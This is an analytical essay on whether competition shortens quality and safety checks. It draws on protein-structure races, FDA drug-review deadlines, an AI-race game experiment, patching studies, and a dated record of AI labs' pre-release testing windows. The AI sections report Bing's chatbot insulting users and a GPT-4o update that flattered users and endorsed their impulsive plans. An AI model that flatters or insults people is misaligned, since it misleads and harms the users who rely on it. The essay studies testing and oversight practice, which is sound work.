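Most software studies measure deadlines rather than rivalry. Scientists often have no deadline but do have rivals, and they get less credit if another team publishes the same discovery first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied how this competition affects the quality of research on the shapes of proteins.

In their model, a scientist who has started a project decides how long to work on it before publishing. More time improves the result, but it also gives a rival more time to publish first. Ignoring the fact that she would rather be paid sooner than later, her payoff is:

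payoff = importance × quality × expected share of the credit

Suppose the winner gets full credit and the loser gets half. A quick job has a quality of 0.8 and a 70 percent chance of coming first, while a careful job has a quality of 0.9 and a 40 percent chance. For a project with an importance of 1, the quick job is worth 0.68 and the careful one 0.63, so a competitor seeking the most credit would hurry. If the loser got 80 percent of the credit, the careful job would be worth 0.79 and the quick one 0.75.

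A project's importance multiplies both payoffs equally, so it wouldn't affect how long a scientist without rivals works. But important projects attract more teams, so the model predicts that scientists do their hastiest work on the most important problems.

### Rushed proteins

Scientists usually find a protein's shape by growing crystals of it, firing X-rays at them and building a model of the atoms that fits the resulting pattern. Nearly all of these models go into the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Hill and Stein combined three of the archive's measures into a quality score: how much detail the X-ray data show, how well the model fits data that the scientist had set aside, and how many of the model's bond angles are implausible. The archive calculates or checks all three itself, so scientists can't inflate them.

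Hill and Stein also needed a measure of importance that didn't depend on how well the work turned out. They defined a project's potential as the predicted number of times other scientists would cite its paper in the first three years. The prediction used only facts known before the project began, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. This measure is rough, since it explained only about 18 percent of the variation in citation rankings.

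A project counted as a race if a second team had already submitted the same or a very similar protein by the time the winner's structure became public. Among 16,215 structures from ordinary university and company laboratories, high-potential projects (at the 90th percentile) were in a race about 10 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for low-potential ones (at the 10th percentile). Scientists finished the high-potential projects about two and a half months faster, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a fall of that size would take an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

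Difficulty seems to explain little of the gap in quality between important proteins and others. When Hill and Stein allowed for the size of the protein, a good predictor of difficulty, the gap shrank by only about 10 percent. They also compared projects by the same lead scientist, in case careless scientists choose important projects, and most of the gap remained.

The paper's best check uses structural-genomics groups, which governments funded to map as wide a variety of proteins as possible. These groups published only 19 percent of their structures in journals, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories, and had less reason to worry about coming second. The quality of their structures also fell as potential rose, but less steeply than at other laboratories. The difference between the two declines is about 0.4 standard deviations.

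| Comparison | Time from X-ray data to submission | Quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| High and low potential, ordinary laboratories | 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 lower |
| The same, allowing for protein size | 2.3 months shorter | 0.6 lower |
| The same, within one scientist's projects | No significant difference | 0.5 lower |
| The same, minus the pattern in structural-genomics groups | More than 4 months shorter | 0.4 lower |

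Hill and Stein call 0.4 a conservative lower bound, because the structural-genomics groups may have cared a little about being first. But the estimate could be too high if the important proteins that ordinary laboratories chose were harder for reasons other than size. The times are also less reliable than the quality scores, because they leave out the months or years spent growing crystals, often the slowest part of the work.

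The structural-genomics groups took an average of 0.6 years to submit a structure, compared with 1.7 years for the others, yet their structures were better on average. They chose simpler proteins and usually didn't write a paper. A team may therefore finish sooner by doing less work, without being less careful.

The direct comparison between races and other projects is the weakest part of the evidence. Scientists in a recorded race finished about five months sooner, but the quality of their structures was not significantly lower. Hill and Stein argue that quality depends on whether a scientist fears a rival, and that the record of actual races is a poor measure of that fear. This is plausible, because the structural biologists in their survey estimated a 57 percent chance of having a rival even for a less prestigious project, while the archive shows races for only 8 percent of structures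 from ordinary laboratories.

Still, this means the case for lower quality depends on a proxy for the threat of a rival. Besides potential, Hill and Stein used whether a protein came from humans, since human proteins are of more medical interest. These proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, took about two months less and had a quality about 0.2 standard deviations lower. If the whole difference came from that small rise in the chance of a race, going from no chance to certainty would lower quality by seven standard deviations. Hill and Stein warn that this comparison is far outside their data. A simpler reading is that recorded races capture only a small part of the competition that scientists feel.

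### Much less time, slightly fewer checks

Hill and Stein ran an experiment within a survey of 309 structural biologists to vary the fear of a rival directly. They asked each biologist to imagine having early results for a project. They randomly told some that the chance of another team working on it was below 10 percent, and told the rest that it was above 90 percent.

The scientists expected to finish in 17 months if a rival was unlikely and in 11 months, about a third less, if one was likely. They also said which of six checks they would do before submitting the paper, such as repeating the key experiments or reviewing the analysis. Their overall score for these checks was only 3.4 percent lower when a rival was likely, but the scores for repeating experiments and running additional ones fell by between 5 and 10 percent.

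So the scientists expected to save a lot of time without skipping many checks. They might work longer hours or rush each check, which the survey didn't ask about. They may also have been reluctant to admit that they would skip anything. About one in ten of the people contacted replied, and nobody knows whether their answers predict what they would do in a real race.

Hill and Stein then extended the survey to other fields, including ecology, optics and social psychology, and received 8,237 complete answers. Scientists in every field expected to finish sooner if they had a likely rival. The effect of a likely rival on checks was negative in 10 of the 11 groups and statistically significant in 9. Structural biologists were unusual mainly in how strongly they expected important projects to attract rivals.

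### Who pays for the repairs?

Later work recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein identified the best version of each protein structure submitted by the end of their data. These versions closed about 75 percent of the gap between the quality of the original structures and the quality Hill and Stein estimate those structures would have had without racing. The first improvement took an average of 3.1 years to appear, and the best version took 4.1.

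The repairs took a lot of work because a scientist who wants a better structure usually has to grow new crystals and start again. Hill and Stein give an example in which a careful team would need a year. If the first team rushes and takes six months, and a second team then spends a year doing the job properly, the same result takes a year and a half of work.

At about $120,000 per structure, scientists have spent an estimated $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion on such repeats since 1971. The lower figure covers the 18,963 repeats that brought a full improvement in quality, and the higher one covers all 54,816 repeated structures. Both probably include some work that scientists would have done anyway, since people also repeat careful experiments. But the estimate leaves out any harm from waiting for better structures. Many drug designers need a detailed structure, and about 35 percent of the original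 structures from ordinary laboratories fell short of a commonly suggested threshold for detail.

### Drug reviewers and the clock

Drug reviewers' work resembles safety testing because they have to judge someone else's product by a certain date, though they don't race each other. Under the US Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to speed up its reviews, and the FDA works to target dates.

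In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drug approvals bunched up in the weeks before review deadlines. They compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The outcomes they compared included black-box warnings, which alert doctors and patients to a significant risk of serious or life-threatening harm.

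| What happened after approval | Odds ratio | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Company discontinued at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. If 2 percent of other drugs were withdrawn, a ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10 percent of those approved just before a deadline were withdrawn. But the confidence interval runs from 2.6 percent to 36 percent, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight increase to a very large one. Because withdrawals are rare, putting a few drugs in the wrong group could change the result considerably.

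FDA staff disputed the study's data in a letter to the journal. In 2012, Carpenter and three other colleagues published a new analysis, which again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. The new analysis offers some support for the first study, but it isn't an independent check because it shares an author with that study and covers the same agency and law.

Even with perfect data, the comparison would be flawed because reviewers can approve straightforward drugs early, so those still under review near the deadline may be the ones with worrying results. Drugs approved after the deadline were probably difficult too, but the main comparison combines them with the early approvals. It is still reasonable to suspect that deadlines led the FDA to miss some problems, but the odds ratios are too uncertain to estimate how many.

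*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2006) found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. Clark Nardinelli, a co-author, also signed the FDA's letter against Carpenter's study. But *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) reports that 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved after the law received a new black-box warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 21.2 before. The 2014 study included withdrawals and followed drugs for up to 16 years, which may explain part of the disagreement.

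Neither comparison tests whether deadlines rushed the reviewers. After 1992, companies may have developed different kinds of drugs, and the FDA may have become more or less willing to issue warnings. The FDA could also have used the fees to hire more reviewers, in which case a faster review might have involved as much work as before.

Faster approval can also mean accepting less evidence. The FDA's accelerated approval lets companies sell drugs for serious diseases based on early signs, such as a laboratory measurement that predicts longer survival, while they collect more data. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* notes that drugs approved through fast routes like this one more often face later safety actions. This could happen even if reviewers had unlimited time, because the trials may have been too small or too short to reveal safety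 problems.

### An AI race with 338 players

Experiments can hold the difficulty of the work constant, unlike the protein and drug data. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had 338 people play an online game in pairs. Each player represented a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds.

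Safe development moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe development one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more in each round, whatever the rival did. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, or 50 each if they tied. But a player who won or tied could then lose everything in a setback:

chance of setback = maximum risk × share of rounds played Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The researchers' two main preregistered predictions were that players would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum of 90 percent than at 60, and that people who generally avoid risk would choose it less often. The results supported neither. Unsafe choices were almost equally common at 60 and 90 percent, and a separate test of people's attitudes to risk did not predict what they chose.

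The payoffs may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who does the same gets 59 points, one for each round plus half the prize. A player who instead chooses Unsafe once finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize unless there is a setback. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, the chance of a setback is 10 percent and the player averages about 99 points. With a maximum of 60 percent, the average is about 103. Being slightly less careful than the rival therefore earns far more points at both levels.

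The Armstrong model has a similar feature, since a team there also gains by cutting safety just enough to get ahead.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices from the second round onwards. The clearest was that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 80 to 90 percent higher if the rival had just chosen it, after adjusting for other factors such as the player's own last move and position in the race. People who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

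The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left the player's first choice out of the analysis (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival had chosen Safe, the estimated effect was reversed, with leaders slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

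These analyses were exploratory, and testing several explanations makes it more likely that one will fit by chance. The effect of the rival's last move has a low enough p-value (0.002) that it would probably appear again in a new experiment. Players' choices also depend on everything that has happened so far, so both players could keep choosing Unsafe for reasons other than copying each other.

Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition made people less careful than they would have been alone. The setbacks also harmed only the player who took the risk, while a company that cuts safety evaluation may pass much of the risk on to the public.

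### When rivals fix faults faster

Competition can also make products better. When several software companies use the same faulty code, each has to release a patch, and users can see who is slow. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) used such shared flaws to measure competition. It found that how quickly a company released a patch depended both on rivals with the same flaw and on companies in other markets that had it.

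Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, lists this with studies of airlines, banks, hotels and legal services in which more competition improved quality. Jo's own results were less favourable to competition. In data on 586 security flaws in web browsers between 2007 and 2016, companies released patches faster when a few of them held most of the market, though this advantage shrank for a dominant company.

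Browsers are free, so companies compete for users through quality and earn money from advertising and search. In Jo's model, users choose between browsers according to their relative security, except for a share B who stay loyal whatever happens. With n similar companies, each chooses a level of security proportional to:

√((1 − B) × (n − 1)) / n

A monopolist spends nothing on security in this model, because its users have nowhere else to go. If there are no loyal users, the formula gives a security level of 0.5 for two companies, 0.47 for three and 0.4 for five. The first rival gives a company a strong reason to invest, but each additional rival weakens that reason slightly, because the company can expect a smaller share of the users. Loyal users also weaken it. If half of all users are loyal, security is about 29 percent lower whenever there are two or more companies.

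Both Jo and Arora et al. measured quality by how quickly a company releases a patch. Speed and quality can't conflict on this measure, because a faster patch always counts as a better one. A company could score well by releasing barely tested patches. The studies therefore show that rivalry can motivate companies to repair known faults, but they provide little evidence about whether it makes companies more careful to find faults before release.

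Public attention also seems to motivate software vendors. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2005), in *An Empirical Analysis of Vendor Response to Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, estimate that announcing a flaw immediately, instead of first telling the company privately, speeds up the patch by almost 29 days. Once a flaw is public, attackers know about it, and customers know the company hasn't fixed it.

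### When does racing lower quality?

Whether a race improves or harms quality depends first on what the people judging the work can see. Users who know about a security flaw can see how long each company takes to fix it, so companies have a reason to be quick. In structural biology, everyone can see who published first, but many scientists outside the field don't know enough to judge a structure's quality. People can compare two AI models' abilities in an afternoon, but they might use a model for months without meeting a dangerous behaviour that appears once in a million conversations. Rivalry is therefore more likely to improve an AI model's visible abilities than its safety, unless outsiders can test and compare safety too.

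The effect of racing on quality also depends on how much extra time would help. Hill and Stein expect racing to lower quality where good work comes from steady effort, but not necessarily where it comes from sudden breakthroughs. Much of safety evaluation is steady work, but if testers have run out of ideas, another month may not help much.

A third difference is whether others can build on hurried work. Hill and Stein describe Charles Sibley, an ornithologist who in 1960 published a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 species. If fear of a rival had made him publish after 350, someone else could have added the rest. But in a trial of its Covid vaccine, AstraZeneca accidentally gave some people half doses, probably because of extreme time pressure. Correcting that study would have meant starting again with new volunteers. Hurried testing of an AI model is more like Sibley's survey if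 the company keeps testing after release and can change the model, since later tests can fill the gaps. It is more like the vaccine trial if the first tests contain a basic mistake, or if people have already downloaded the model.

A race does less damage if there is less to lose by coming second. Some scientific journals, including *eLife* and *PLOS Biology*, have promised not to penalise a paper because another team published similar results shortly before. Hill and Stein do not recommend less competition overall, because competition also encourages scientists to work hard and publish promptly.

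Structural biologists once had a more direct solution. In the early days of the field, a team that announced it had grown crystals of a protein could usually expect others to leave that protein alone, and take its time over the structure. Competition is useful while nobody knows which team will manage to grow the crystals, but after one team has succeeded, a second mostly duplicates its work. As the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer, this norm became too hard to enforce, and structural biologists now keep their projects secret.

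## How long have AI models been tested before release?

There is no public archive for AI models comparable to the one in structural biology, which dates every protein structure. Finding out how long a company tested a model requires combining the company's own documents with accounts by outside testers and press reports, many of which rely on anonymous sources.

A model can also have several testing windows. Outside testers may get an early checkpoint (a version saved during training) months before release, while the staff who check for catastrophic risks get the final version only a week before. Both are correct figures for testing time, but comparing one model's longer window with another's shorter one would exaggerate any change.

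### Nine months for GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text a user typed in. OpenAI at first released only the smallest of four versions, because it feared misuse of the larger ones. It released the second in May, the third in August and the largest in November.

OpenAI and its partners used the time for research. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the third version and 6.07 for the second. OpenAI said the small gain over the third version made it more inclined to release the largest. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by November.

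By then, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and others had released larger models since August. OpenAI still kept to its plan because it wanted to give other developers a complete example of a staged release. But it wasn't selling GPT-2, so it lost little by being overtaken, and some of the other groups were also holding back their largest models. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers called the staged release a publicity stunt.

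### Six months for GPT-4, but not for everyone

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it, with a system card, on 14 March 2023. According to press reports, testing lasted six months. This period is better documented than most because several outside testers have described their work publicly by name. One of them, Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, told the Financial Times (2023) that she hadn't expected such detailed guidance on using the technology in a cyberattack on military systems. She and other security testers also found that the model's answers became considerably safer during testing, so the six months included time for fixes as well as tests.

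Some members of the public used a version of GPT-4 five weeks before OpenAI launched it. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, launched a chatbot in its search engine Bing on 7 February 2023, a day after Google announced a rival chatbot called Bard. Microsoft later confirmed that Bing was running on GPT-4. The Indian news outlet Madhyamam, summarising an investigation by the *New Yorker*, reports that Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 on Bing in India without clearance from a safety board that it shared with OpenAI, and against OpenAI's advice.

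Bing's chatbot began insulting users soon after its release. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or provoke answers in a tone the company hadn't intended. Microsoft then limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day.

It is unclear whether more time would have helped. Microsoft had tested versions of the chatbot in India since late 2020, though Semafor notes that it did not reveal this at first. Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft* reports that users there received similarly rude replies in November 2022. The underlying model changed during those two years, so the version that Microsoft launched had a shorter test, but the fault had appeared three months before the launch. The formula for escaped defects in the first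 section assumes that a team repairs every defect it finds, whereas Microsoft either missed the complaints or didn't act on them in time.

Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi defended testing with the public by saying, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

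### One week or ten for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The model was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, under which it tests models for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. In a *Washington Post* report reprinted in the Sun Journal, three anonymous people said that some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet the launch date. Before the tests began, the company had already invited staff to a launch party.

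A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, confirmed that the tests took one week. He said that this was enough time to complete them but that the timing had been "squeezed", and added, "Let's not do it again." An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners. Critics and the company agree on how long the tests took, so the length is hardly in doubt.

The team had anticipated the problem. In April it agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. It also rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. These are sensible ways to protect testing when nobody will move the launch date. They did less for the advisers who had to interpret the results, and the team warned those advisers that they would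 have little time.

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), published on 8 August, 87 days after the model's launch, describes a much longer testing process. More than 100 outside testers worked on successive versions from early March to late June, starting about ten weeks before the launch and ending about six weeks after it. Many of the tests concerned new voice features that OpenAI had still not released by then.

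Testing time fell by about 60 percent if GPT-4's six months are compared with GPT-4o's ten weeks. This is fairer than using GPT-4o's one week, which gives a cut of 96 percent, because the six months covered testing and repairs on successive versions of GPT-4, while the week covered one set of tests on a nearly finished model. GPT-4o was also a smaller advance. It matched an existing model on English text and code, and staff expected it to pass.

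### The Financial Times report

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its newest models. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the report, eight people familiar with the matter described testing as less thorough than before, with less time and fewer resources for reducing risks. The report attributed the hurry to pressure from competitors. It came days before OpenAI released o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

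Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and many other articles repeated the story but added no independent evidence. Most of the quotations come from unnamed people. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes one person who was testing o3 and recalled "more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important". City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes a named source, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who complained that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do.

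The report also made two complaints about the content of the tests, which The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes:

- OpenAI had promised to check for misuse by giving models extra training on dangerous subjects, to see how much harm a determined user could get from them. It had done this only with older, less capable models.
- It sometimes tested checkpoints and then went on developing the model, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

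OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were almost identical to the models it released. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said there was no agreed standard for procedures like the extra training. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's new safety framework, which came out the same week as o3. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that the framework dropped pre-release tests of whether a model could manipulate people.

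In these replies, OpenAI defended the short tests and did not dispute their length. Eight is also a large number of anonymous sources for one report, though unhappy testers are more likely than contented ones to contact a journalist. When Sherwood News itself approached OpenAI's outside testers in 2024, most said the process was robust and the company seemed to take safety seriously. They were describing earlier models, so both reports may be right.

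### The flattering update

On 24 April 2025, eight days after releasing o3, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, the company had noticed the problem, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

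According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery.

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of its release tests measured flattery. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, while some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI decided to release it based on the users' approval, despite the testers' unease.

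OpenAI attributes the problem to a missing test and a bad decision, not to a shortage of time. A longer run of the same tests would have produced the same results. The company may prefer to admit a gap in its methods rather than a rushed schedule, and it doesn't say how many days the tests took. Competition could have influenced the decision, because a company that competes for users has a reason to trust what they like, but more testing time wouldn't solve that problem.

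The case also shows that a list of new models leaves out major updates to existing ones. OpenAI had made five such updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year. It didn't announce this one in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle.

### Late and missing system cards

Several companies released models in 2025 before publishing the results of their safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental version on 25 March and published its model card on 16 April, 22 days later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published its model card on 20 August, 42 days later.

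These delays are easy to date, but they are poor evidence about testing. A card may be late because the company finished its tests before release and took three weeks to write them up, or because it was still testing while people used the model. The delays also did not get steadily longer. Google's and xAI's were shorter than the 87 days OpenAI took for GPT-4o in 2024, and Google and xAI both published cards on release day for their next big models, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1, in November 2025.

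The Chinese company DeepSeek published a technical paper with its R1 model in January 2025. Anyone could already download the model when the results of DeepSeek's own safety tests appeared that September, in a revised version of the paper published in the journal *Nature*.

The timing of outside testers' reports varies just as much. According to METR's list of its evaluations, it reported on OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4.5 on the days they came out. Its reports came 39 days after release for Anthropic's Claude 3.7, 86 days for GPT-4o and 132 days for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR worked with the companies on all of these and may have had access to the models long before it published. It tested DeepSeek's models without the company's involvement, and reported on V3 48 days after release and on R1 44 days after release.

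### The record in 2026

METR had a limited time window in March 2026 to test an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. It estimated that the model could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours or more, with a margin of error of 8.5 to 55 hours. The model had reached the limits of METR's method, so more time might not have narrowed the estimate much without harder tasks.

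By June, some outside testers were getting deeper access to models than before. METR received the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as a version without the usual safeguards and the model's unedited reasoning (METR, 2026). In 2024, Google had let outside groups use Gemini 1.5 Pro only as a black box. Better access can make each day of testing more productive. However, OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication.

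OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow "in the coming days". Like GPT-2, it was released in stages, but the stages were days apart instead of months.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on release day, gives some clues about how long Astra was tested. OpenAI tightened security because of the Hugging Face break-in, which it disclosed in July. Soon after tightening security, it realised that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, so it had worrying early results some weeks before release. One of its hacking tests used software flaws made public between June and August, so at least some testing took place in the last weeks before release. The UK government's AI Security Institute didn't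 finish one group of tests and noted that it had limited time.

OpenAI kept correcting the card after publication. On 22 September, it revised results from a health advice test because it had set the test up wrongly. Such mistakes can happen without any rush, but the correction came after Astra had been on sale for nearly three weeks.

Competition was close at the time. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) cited an index on his blog that placed OpenAI's Astra five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and also below Meta's newly released Muse Spark 1.3. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace of releases. OpenAI was therefore under pressure to release, but it had also paused some training and added security checks that summer.

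### Did testing windows shrink?

The table lists a rival's release or event where one came close by.

| Model and release | Testing window | What came out, and when | Rival nearby | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Feb to Nov 2019 | Nine months from smallest to largest version | Findings in Aug and Nov, with a model card | Larger models from other groups | Company documents |
| Bing chatbot, 7 Feb 2023 | Versions tested in India from late 2020 | Posts about faults the same month | Google's Bard, announced 6 Feb | Company posts, press |
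| GPT-4, 14 Mar 2023 | About six months | System card, same day | Claude, same day | Company documents, named testers |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 15 Feb 2024 | "A number of weeks" for outside testers | Technical report | Claude 3, 4 Mar | Company document |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | One week for catastrophic risks, ten for outside testers | System card, 8 Aug | Google's conference, 14 May | Anonymous staff, company document |
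| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 Mar 2025 | Not known | Model card, 16 Apr | DeepSeek's updated V3, 24 Mar | Company document |
| GPT-4.1, 14 Apr 2025 | Not known | No system card | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 Mar | Company statement |
| o3, 16 Apr 2025 | Days for some testers | System card, same day | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 17 Apr | Eight people, mostly anonymous |
| GPT-4o update, 24 Apr 2025 | Not known | Full explanation, 2 May | Alibaba's Qwen3, 28 Apr | Company document |
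| Grok 4, 9 Jul 2025 | Not known | Model card, 20 Aug | Moonshot's Kimi K2, 11 Jul | Company document |
| GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 | Four weeks for METR | System card, same day | Claude Opus 4.1, 5 Aug | Outside tester |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Apr 2026 | Limited window in March for METR | System card, with the announcement | – | Outside tester, press |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Not known, but METR had the final checkpoint | METR's report, 26 June | – | Outside tester |
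| GPT-6 Astra, 3 Sept 2026 | Probably some weeks | System card, same day, with later corrections | Muse Spark 1.3, just before | Company document |

OpenAI's pre-release testing periods got shorter between GPT-4 in 2023 and o3 in 2025. This trend is fairly clear because both the *Financial Times* report and OpenAI's own account of GPT-4o support it, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the figures measure different things.

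The fall in testing time did not continue with GPT-5. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's collection of such dates, METR got access on 10 July 2025, four weeks before release, and actively tested the model for three of those weeks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from July 2025, considers at least 20 working days, or four weeks, appropriate for most such evaluations. OpenAI may have responded to the criticism in April or to the approaching European rules, or it may have had more time. METR's access period also doesn't show how long OpenAI's own staff had to test the model.

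The record doesn't show whether testing periods got shorter at the other companies. Google's "a number of weeks" is too vague to compare with later testing periods, and a late model card doesn't establish when testing took place.

The rival releases in the table are weak evidence that companies react to each other, because releases would often fall close together by chance. If a company has five rivals and each releases four models a year at random times, the chance that at least one rival release falls within a week of any given date is about 54 percent (1 − e^(−20 × 14/365)). Google announced Bard a day before Bing's chatbot launched, which looks more deliberate, but companies choose announcement dates for publicity, often after most of the testing is over.

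### Could automation explain the shorter windows?

OpenAI's defence is reasonable in principle. A computer can send a model thousands of harmful requests overnight, and a team that has already written a test can run it again on the next model in hours. How much time this saves depends on the work that people still have to do:

new window = old window × (h + (1 − h)/k)

Here h is the share of the work that people must do, and k is how many times faster automation makes the rest. If people must do 20 percent of the work and automation makes the rest ten times faster, six months becomes about seven weeks. To get from six months to one week, people would have to do less than 4 percent of the work, even if the automated part took no time. To get from ten weeks to one, they could do at most 10 percent.

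Automation alone is therefore unlikely to explain why testing time fell from months to days in early 2025. OpenAI could have made up for some of the lost time by hiring more testers or by starting on earlier checkpoints, as it did with GPT-4o. But new dangers can take time to find. According to Windows Central's summary of the *Financial Times* report, testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only two months into their work. Testers of later models would know to look for those abilities at once, but not for new ones.

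The defence is stronger for 2026. To look for misbehaviour in Astra, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 tasks from its own engineers' coding work, and it used other models to invent attacks. Jeremy Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that by mid-August OpenAI's research division was using 3.1 days of AI agents' work for each day of human work. Yet people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. If safety testing is similar, much of it is still limited by how fast people can work.

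### Are releases closer together?

The answer depends on what counts as a major release. Counting only whole version numbers gives these intervals:

| Company | Versions counted | Months between them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 16, 33, 29, 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 8, 15 |
| Google | Gemini 1, 2, 3 | 12, 11 |
| xAI | Grok 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9, 6, 5 |
| Meta | Llama 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 9, 12 |

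Only xAI's intervals got steadily shorter by a clear margin. Anthropic's and Meta's got longer, and OpenAI's got longer before they got shorter.

Companies choose their own version numbers, however, and have increasingly released big improvements under decimal ones. Not counting small and specialised versions, OpenAI released two main models in 2023 (GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo), three in 2024 and six in 2025, so its average interval between releases fell from six months to two. Anthropic used three new version numbers in 2023, two in 2024 and four in 2025, then released or announced at least four more models between February and early September 2026. Google went from one new Gemini version in 2023 to two in each of the next two years. Releases have become much more frequent at OpenAI and somewhat more frequent at Anthropic, while Google's record is too short to show much.

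A company can release models often without shortening its tests if the testing periods overlap, as Mozilla's did. A model made by adding some training to an existing one may also need less testing than an entirely new one.

But outside testers have had more models to cover. METR's list has one report from 2023, covering both GPT-4 and Claude, and three from 2024. By 4 April 2025, it had five from that year. Unless METR grew as fast as the number of models it tested, it had fewer hours for each one, even if the companies gave it access just as early.

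## When have AI companies delayed or withheld a model?

Delays in releasing finished models are evidence against a simple race to the bottom, in which no company would hold back a model while its rivals were selling theirs. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was an early example, though OpenAI had no customers waiting for it. The delays of 2026 are better evidence because by then the companies were competing for large revenues.

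| What stopped or waited | Main reason given | How long |
|---|---|---|
| General release of Claude Mythos | Safeguards against hacking not ready | About four months, February to June |
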